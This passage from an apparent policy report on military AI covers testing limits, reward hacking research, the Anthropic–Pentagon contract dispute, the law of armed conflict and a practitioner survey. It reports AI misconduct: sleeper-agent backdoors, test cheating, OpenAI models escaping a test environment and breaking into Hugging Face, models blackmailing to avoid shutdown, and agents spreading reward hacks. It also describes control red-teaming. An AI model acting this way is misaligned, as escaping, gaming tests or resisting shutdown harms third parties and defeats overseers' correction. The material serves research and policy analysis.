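They could also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering. CNAS notes that models sometimes state in this reasoning that they intend to deceive or to get round an instruction. It warns buyers against simply penalising such statements, because developers may then train models to stop writing them without stopping the behaviour. This method may also be getting less effective. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models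 at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is a poorer guide for monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore wants to inspect models' internal activity directly. A military user might need the developer's help to do this.

Deliberate attacks don't necessarily expose hidden behaviour either. CNAS describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared in their input. The models passed standard safety tests. The hidden behaviour also survived further safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to. Adversarial training is about as close as a laboratory comes to an enemy's probing. Because the researchers planted the behaviour,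 the experiment shows that it can last but not how often it would arise by accident.

### What 3,000 clean missions would establish

An army might accept that any single test can mislead and still trust a long record. Suppose a system completes 3,000 missions without a fault. If each mission independently goes wrong with probability p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The usual standard of 95 per cent confidence rules out any failure rate that would have produced so clean a record less than one time in 20. The limit is therefore the p that solves

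(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. A force that flew 100,000 missions a year could still suffer 100 failures a year without contradicting the record. To support a limit of one failure in 10,000, the strictest standard that Khlaaf and Myers West describe, it would need about 30,000 clean missions.

This is a good result for a drone's motor but a much weaker one for a learned goal, because the calculation assumes that future missions will resemble past ones. Even if the CoinRun agent had completed three million levels with the coin at the right-hand end, that record wouldn't have shown what the agent would do if the coin were somewhere else.

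Rare situations cause the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If a system always fails in a situation that arises once in 100,000 missions, there is a 97 per cent chance that the situation won't arise in 3,000 missions. For a situation that never arises in wartime, such as the first week of a ceasefire, the chance is 100 per cent however many wartime missions there are. But an enemy can make a rare situation common. If it discovers that a pattern of paint makes the system fail, it will use that pattern on all its trucks.

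The record also has to be accurate. If investigators notice only one fault in ten, 3,000 apparently clean missions support an upper limit on the fault rate of about 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. This is a serious problem for errors that look like successes, such as killing a farmer whom the army then records as a fighter. The count should also restart with each new version of the model, so under the Pentagon's 30-day target few versions might serve long enough to build much of a record.

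### What tests of present models have found

Research on how today's models learn wrong goals mostly concerns commercial language models in tests, and none of it comes from combat. Because it focuses on language models, it is more relevant to planning and intelligence software than to drone guidance.

AI models often cheat on tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, found that at least one in six of the models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating, according to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that every advanced model it tested either cheated or tried to. An army that ranked the models METR tested by the number of tasks they completed would have mistaken cheating for skill.

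In July 2026, two OpenAI models harmed an outside company while pursuing a test score. OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities in a supposedly isolated environment. According to CNAS, the models found unknown software flaws, moved through OpenAI's network to a computer with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face, a public library of AI models and data, held the answers to the test. They then broke into its systems using stolen passwords and more software flaws. The damage was limited, but OpenAI seems to have learned of the break-in only about a week later, when Hugging Face described it publicly. Hugging Face was able to discover the problem and make itself heard, but in a war the victim might be an enemy or a foreign civilian whose account the army has little reason to believe.

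Cheating can also lead to other misbehaviour. In research from November 2025 that CNAS summarises, Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack in one setting became more likely to sabotage, deceive and cooperate with malicious users in others. After standard safety training, they looked aligned on prompts like those in the training but remained misaligned on other tasks. Telling a model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better. It still hacked but didn't misbehave more generally, perhaps because it hadn't learned to treat hacking as breaking rules. The result suggests that a model rewarded for faking success in one military task might become less trustworthy in others that no enemy had tested.

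Good behaviour can spread too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. The Anthropic researchers tried two kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4:

| Training | Average rate of misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
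|---|---|
| None of the new training | 22 per cent |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15 per cent |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reasoned about ethics | About 3 per cent |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | About zero |

The advice came from ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. Training on it still changed what the model did when it controlled an email account and faced shutdown. This training also needed far less data, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour.

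Training on cases that closely resembled the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits, so the developers lost a warning sign without removing much of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Repairs in wartime could easily be this narrow. After an incident, engineers under pressure collect similar cases and train the system to handle them. If military models respond as Claude did, the incident won't recur in the same form, and officers may conclude that they have corrected the goal. The better method would be to teach the system general principles that no particular incident called for. AI companies have commercial reasons to develop such methods, but fighting an enemy doesn't give them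 a reason to.

Kutasov and colleagues also found a possible reason why safety training might not carry over to military use. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations, and they think that when the model had to act with tools, it fell back on what it had learned from science fiction and other text. It also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. An army might create both conditions by putting a commercial model into a command system under a new name. CNAS adds that soldiers sometimes need a model to keep secrets, deceive an enemy or help use force, all of which developers usually train it to avoid. Anyone who relaxes those limits for authorised uses has to make sure the model still follows them elsewhere.

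The researchers don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking where training rewards it, and they experimented mostly on small and mid-sized models from one company. In a more recent and less encouraging assessment from Anthropic, Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some training does carry over widely, as it did with ethical advice, but developers can't yet count on this.

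When an army uses many AI agents together, they may also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six advanced models and 20,111 agents, some of which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

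Most agents copied a cheat even when its label showed that it had been rejected, and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. This is evidence against the idea that exposure leads to correction. If planning agents shared a log of past operations, an officer could catch one of them faking a result and mark the entry as unacceptable, but the others could still copy it.

Real incidents suggest, though less clearly, that this can also happen outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of agents in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. The foundation cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged bad behaviour more than it caused it.

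### What a long campaign could add

A long war exposes AI systems to more variety than engineers would think to include in training. The systems meet new seasons, terrain, weapons and tricks, and they take part in retreats, sieges, local truces and prisoner exchanges. The enemy also tries to break whatever regularities they rely on, which is why CNAS expects hidden misalignment to surface more readily in conflict. In the CoinRun experiments, the coin had to be moved in only about 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels, which suggests that even a little of this variety could help a lot. If one mission in 50 rewarded the intended goal and punished the wrong one, a military system might learn the difference even if nobody had foreseen it.

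This is a strong argument for wrong goals that diverge from the intended one during battle. It also has some force for those that diverge outside battle, since truces and occupations can happen in the middle of a war. But it depends on how the system's actions are scored. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin during training, the game still gave points only for the coin, so the agent learned that running to the wall earned nothing. An army's records may not capture this kind of failure. If a strike breaks a local truce and destroys three vehicles, but the record shows only the vehicles destroyed, a system trained on that record learns to do it again.

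Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels where the coin had been moved, but gave it no reward there. Their algorithm, which the company Aligned AI owns, compared these levels with the earlier ones and identified two possible goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. An agent that pursued both got the coin in 65.42 per cent of new levels. The algorithm could not determine which goal was right, so a person had to choose between them. When a person looked at an example of each and chose the coin, the figure rose to 71.70 per cent, compared with 59.13 per cent for the ordinary agent.

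Shah and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, in which a system considers several possible goals and asks a human when they conflict. They warn that it might ask too often to be useful. In war, it would also have to work when jamming had cut its link to that human.

The shield-collecting agent's mistake had a simpler fix. Shah and colleagues trained another agent in games of 100 steps instead of 25, long enough for the monsters to disappear, and it learned to go back to collecting apples. An army could likewise add simulated ceasefires and occupations to a system's training and score its behavior in them. But it would have to fund that work during the war, when the same engineers could be making the system better at winning.

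## Do buyers, laws and markets reward what the enemy does not?

An army at war may not pay engineers to simulate ceasefires, but others also influence which AI systems stay in use. Businesses buy the language models that armies later adapt, legislatures can require tests, and governments can accept limits on their own weapons. Any of them could reward care for civilians, restraint in a crisis or correctly learned goals when the enemy doesn't.

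### What commercial customers pay for

Of the three properties that battlefield opponents do not test, ordinary customers reward correctly learned goals the most. A law firm wants a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent court cases. A software company wants an agent that repairs a fault instead of deleting the test that reveals it. A bank wants a chatbot that won't embarrass it by insulting people. Developers who want these customers have a strong reason to reduce reward hacking and other visible misbehaviour, and an army that later buys the model benefits too.

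Commercial buyers pay much less for AI that avoids civilian harm or escalation in war than for AI that is free of misaligned goals. Makers of self-driving cars need software that recognises pedestrians, but that software doesn't have to tell a farmer with a shovel from a soldier with a rifle. Many businesses want a model that can calm an angry customer, but very few need one that can advise on a naval blockade.

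*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why commercial incentives to make products safe may be weaker for AI. Companies usually make products safe because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators set standards. With AI, customers often can't judge how safe a product is, and they have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers. Courts and regulators may also be slow to understand a new technology. A company that takes more care may then lose business to one that releases its product sooner, even if both would prefer that everyone took more care.

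Rare disasters are a further difficulty, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and its product has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected losses are

to everyone = 0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion

to the company = 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

A $2 billion repair that removed the risk would be well worth the money to society but not to the company's owners. These figures are invented, and they assume that a court would take everything the company has. If a war began partly because of a model's advice, a court would first have to establish that the advice had caused it.

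Commercial pressure may lead to too little research even on learned goals. CNAS points out that AI laboratories compete for market share, and that their valuations depend on visible signs of having the best model. A laboratory that moves scarce researchers and computing power to future alignment problems may fall behind now. It may also get little credit, because outsiders can't easily tell whether its alignment work is adequate. CNAS therefore expects laboratories to invest too little and wants federal research agencies to fund some of the work. It bases this expectation on incentives and doesn't compare what laboratories spend with what they ought to spend. Laboratories do pay for some of this research, including Anthropic's work on teaching ethical principles.

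### Which safety scores rise with capability

Customers pay for more capable models, so any safety property that improves as models become more capable needs no separate reward. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined which safety properties improve with capability. They combined dozens of language models' scores on tests of general ability into one capability score, using the weighted average that best captures how the models differ. They then calculated how strongly this score correlated with the models' results on safety tests.

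| What the safety test measured | How results changed as capability rose |
|---|---|
| Whether judges preferred the model's answers in conversation | Improved strongly |
| Knowledge of common moral judgements | Improved strongly |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions | Improved strongly |
| Avoiding social bias | Little clear improvement |
| Resisting prompts designed to defeat its safety training | Little clear improvement |
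| Avoiding harmful and power-seeking acts in text-based games | Little clear improvement |
| Lacking knowledge useful for making weapons | Got worse |

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary capability progress as safety progress. A developer could do this without lying, by publishing a rising score on a test of moral knowledge. But a model that knows most people condemn killing civilians may still recommend it when given a goal that civilians obstruct. The text-based games come closer to testing what a model does to achieve a goal, and capability helped little in them.

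None of these tests covered identifying civilians on a battlefield or advising a government in a crisis, and the models are now old. A correlation can't show what caused an improvement, since the companies with the largest models may also spend the most on safety training. Still, the results give a buyer good reason to ask whether a safety score would have risen anyway.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

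Military buyers could pay for safety properties that commercial customers neglect. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how one such buyer responded when a supplier insisted on limits. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and both sides accepted most of the facts in it.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the limits. The Pentagon didn't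 treat the limits as a security risk at the time, and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", a demand that Hegseth extended to every AI contract in a January 2026 memorandum. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

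The Pentagon mainly objected to a company being able to veto lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation could hardly rely on such a call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

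On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

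On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon formally applied the label on 3 March. The next morning Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

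OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In *Our Agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it said that it had accepted use for all lawful purposes and that its models would not conduct mass domestic surveillance or direct autonomous weapons. To enforce these limits, it relied on existing laws and policies named in the contract, running the models in the cloud with its own safety software, and involving OpenAI staff with security clearances. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater".

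Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on weapons sound similar but differ in substance. Anthropic wanted to prohibit a use even where the law allowed it. OpenAI's limit applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, and that policy permits some autonomous weapons after senior officials review them. OpenAI's approach gives it more technical control over the model than Anthropic had, but gives the government more say over acceptable uses.

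### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August for the company on almost all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a fair process and exceeded the statute, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the company showed that it couldn't access, change or shut down a model it had delivered, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

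The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work.

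On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

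### A penalty for safety, or a quarrel over who decides?

Most of the evidence suggests that the two sides were fighting over who decides how the military may use Claude. The Pentagon had used the model under the same limits for more than a year. Hegseth objected to Anthropic having a veto and didn't claim that the model was unsafe. His department then signed with OpenAI, which also said it opposed domestic mass surveillance and AI-directed weapons. Judge Lin found that the department also wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised the government in public.

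Anthropic's two limits were promises by a customer about how to use Claude, not safety properties of the model. If the Pentagon had accepted them, Claude would have been no better at recognising civilians, but soldiers would have had fewer chances to rely on it when it couldn't recognise them.

The dispute may still discourage safety, whatever the Pentagon's motive. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an April order in which the appeals judges said that a refusal by Anthropic prompted the label. The company told its customer that the product wasn't ready for a particular job, and it lost the contract and faced possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Suppliers that had never raised the issue were in a better position. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they should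 keep quiet about a model's weaknesses, or at least not insist that a contract reflect them.

Katsas's reasoning could extend this pressure to how models are trained. If a buyer may treat a supplier as a security risk because it might train a model to refuse some tasks, other suppliers have a reason to train models that refuse less. A refusal can endanger soldiers if the task is legitimate and urgent, but it can also be the last safeguard when an order is unlawful or the model correctly recognises that it can't do the task.

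At the May hearing, Katsas also worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the Pentagon rejected every model whose behaviour it couldn't predict, developers would have a strong incentive to make their models predictable. But this concern applies equally to Anthropic's competitors. In the California case, the only factor specific to Anthropic that the government still relied on was a lack of trust in the company.

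Even if Anthropic ultimately won its case, the Pentagon wouldn't have to buy Claude, since Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose its suppliers. It could choose one that asked for fewer limits. Going without Claude would make it harder to check other models. CNAS recommends that agencies buy from at least two independent developers so that they can use one company's model to test another's.

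The wider government still values Anthropic's work. In April 2026, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying its Mythos model, and Amodei discussed further collaboration with the White House. A supplier with an exceptionally capable product may be able to insist on limits that would ruin a supplier with a weaker one.

Paul Scharre thinks better rules needn't slow the Pentagon much. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he attributes the slow adoption of AI to bureaucracy, purchasing procedures and military culture, and calls it a fallacy to blame ethics. He supports the emphasis on speed but says the Pentagon's methods for making sure AI works as intended must catch up.

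### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict is the oldest external reason for an army to protect civilians. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, to take feasible precautions, and to cancel an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. These duties still apply when an attacker uses a neural network, and even if the enemy violates them.

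The law doesn't specify how often a targeting system may be wrong. Whether an attack is lawful depends mainly on what the commander could reasonably have known at the time. A commander who relied on a well-tested system and had no reason to suspect a fault may have acted lawfully even if the system selected a school as a target. Prosecutors generally have to show a guilty state of mind, which is hard when an officer believed what the software reported. The law therefore gives armies a clear reason to avoid systems they know to be indiscriminate, but a weaker reason to look for faults they don't know about.

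Armies also do most of the checking themselves. States that have joined the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons would be lawful, but they don't have to publish the results. The International Criminal Court can prosecute individuals, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel haven't joined it, so it has difficulty trying their soldiers.

Two cyber weapons show how much depends on the designers. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, had spread to computers in about 150 countries by 2010, but Scharre explains that its safeguards prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine in 2017, had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion of damage around the world. Stuxnet's safeguards protected computers outside Iran, so Iran's defences can't explain them. Its designers may have cared about the law, or may only have wanted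 to avoid detection.

The law does less to limit escalation. A strike on a military radar station can satisfy every rule about protecting civilians and still make an enemy fear a nuclear attack. The law also does not directly regulate what goal an AI system has learned, and applies only if that goal leads to an unlawful act.

### Binding rules and pledges

Domestic statutes and international agreements could cover some of what the law of armed conflict omits. They differ in whether they are binding and in who could discover a violation. Sections 1533, 1535 and 6603 in the table are from the US defence act for 2026.

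| Rule or pledge | Does it bind? | Which neglected property could it improve? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes | Protection of civilians | Mainly the army itself, sometimes courts |
| Section 1533: a standard framework for assessing AI models | Yes, on the Pentagon | Any of the three, if the framework tests for it | Congress |
| Section 1535: a senior committee on policy for advanced AI | Yes, on the Pentagon | Learned goals and escalation, if the committee takes them up | Congress |
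| Section 6603: testing standards before purchase | Yes, on intelligence agencies | Learned goals, and mistakes in intelligence that lead to wrong targets | Congress, partly in secret |
| Pledges of human control over nuclear use | No | Restraint in a crisis | Hardly anyone outside the state concerned |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons | Only if states agree to one and join it | Protection of civilians and perhaps restraint | Whoever the treaty appoints, if anyone |

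The 2026 defence act requires the government to build its own ability to test AI, which addresses a weakness. Section 6603 also covers commercial models that intelligence agencies use on classified networks. The Pentagon board that Hegseth created to remove obstacles can't waive these requirements because they are statutory.

But a framework rewards only what it measures. If officials chose tests of moral knowledge, suppliers could improve their results just by building more capable models. CNAS proposes a harder kind of test, in which specialists assume that a model is working against its operators and check whether the safeguards would stop it. They would give a team the same access as the model, for instance to email and computer code, and ask the team to cause harm without getting caught. Enemies usually attack a system from outside, so this exercise could reveal weaknesses that combat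 would not.

Congress can also pass a requirement that changes little, as the cuts to the civilian-protection programme suggest. The testing provisions don't by themselves force officials to reject a model that performs badly, and the pressure to deploy new models within 30 days gives them a reason to accept it.

The executive branch can change its own policies more easily. In June 2026 the president issued a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and to adopt the newest AI models faster (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). A rewrite could strengthen or weaken the reviews that Horowitz considers useful. After the Anthropic dispute, members of Congress introduced several bills that would put limits like Anthropic's into law. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower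 rule barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a proposal to also bar AI from choosing nuclear targets.

Most commitments on nuclear weapons are pledges. The United States, Britain and France jointly committed in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear use, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. These pledges are easy to keep because leaders don't want to surrender the decision anyway. The pledges also leave room for a great deal of AI, since a president who has five minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning still controls the launch.

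Other governments also can't verify the pledges. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to learn whether a computer could launch the missiles, they would need access to some of a state's most secret software. Even then, engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. A pledge may still help by giving the government's own officials grounds to object to automation and by making a public reversal embarrassing.

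States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a state that wants no limits can block a text that nearly everyone else supports. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among those opposed. Even if the group agrees on the elements, governments would still have to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

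Compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons would also be hard to check, because the same drone can wait for a pilot's command or attack by itself, depending on its software. Investigators could examine wreckage, as Ukrainians did with the Russian drone that chose its own target, but usually only after an attack. A ban on weapons that target people would be easier to check than a general requirement for "meaningful" human control, because investigators could at least look for software that recognises people.

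### What security practitioners want

The people who buy and use military AI might reward these neglected properties if they wanted them, even without pressure from an enemy or a court. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed such people for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They invited 350 people through professional networks and recommendations, and 111 completed the survey. Of the 111, 87 per cent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents could receive $150, and 16 of them answered in an interview.

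The survey asked which red lines respondents would propose "to prevent escalation or large-scale harm":

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96 per cent |
| AI must not autonomously control nuclear command systems | 89 per cent |
| AI must not start military actions that could lead to escalation between states | 70 per cent |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67 per cent |
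| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65 per cent |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56 per cent |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52 per cent |

Support is strongest where governments have already made pledges. Small majorities favoured the limits in the last two lines, which resemble those that Anthropic refused to drop. This suggests that people outside Silicon Valley share Anthropic's concerns, though the respondents weren't asked whether a supplier should be able to impose such limits on the Pentagon.

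Respondents also worried about speed, with 62 per cent ranking decisions that move too fast for human command among the top three risks of military AI. Fifty-four per cent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 per cent expected it to reduce that risk. Among the 42 people who answered the nuclear questions, 62 per cent ranked mistaken or ambiguous AI-assisted warnings among the top three risks, a problem that a pledge to leave the final decision to a human does little to address.

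The survey's most alarming result needs more caution. Respondents were asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership. In the report's foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, wrote that a majority of respondents put the risk at or above the level they could accept. That majority was 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. This is about 34 people, fewer than a third of the full sample, and some of them chose the same range for both answers.

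The median respondent gave a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of estimates ran from 15 to 75 per cent. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreports the median as 33 per cent of respondents expecting this to happen.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, supported the survey financially and as a partner. The researchers say they alone were responsible for the analysis. The sample is a more likely source of bias, because people who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it. All the respondents were based in the United States, and the researchers don't claim the sample represents American security officials in general. They also kept the answer options in a fixed order,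 which can influence what people choose.

With those limits in mind, the survey suggests that many practitioners want more care than the Pentagon's strategy rewards. Of the respondents, 32 per cent favoured safety over speed, 29 per cent favoured speed and 38 per cent wanted a balance. About three quarters considered testing and evaluation effective against catastrophic risks, but in written answers respondents complained that the government couldn't test AI independently and relied on what suppliers told it. They had the least confidence in international coordination, although 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.
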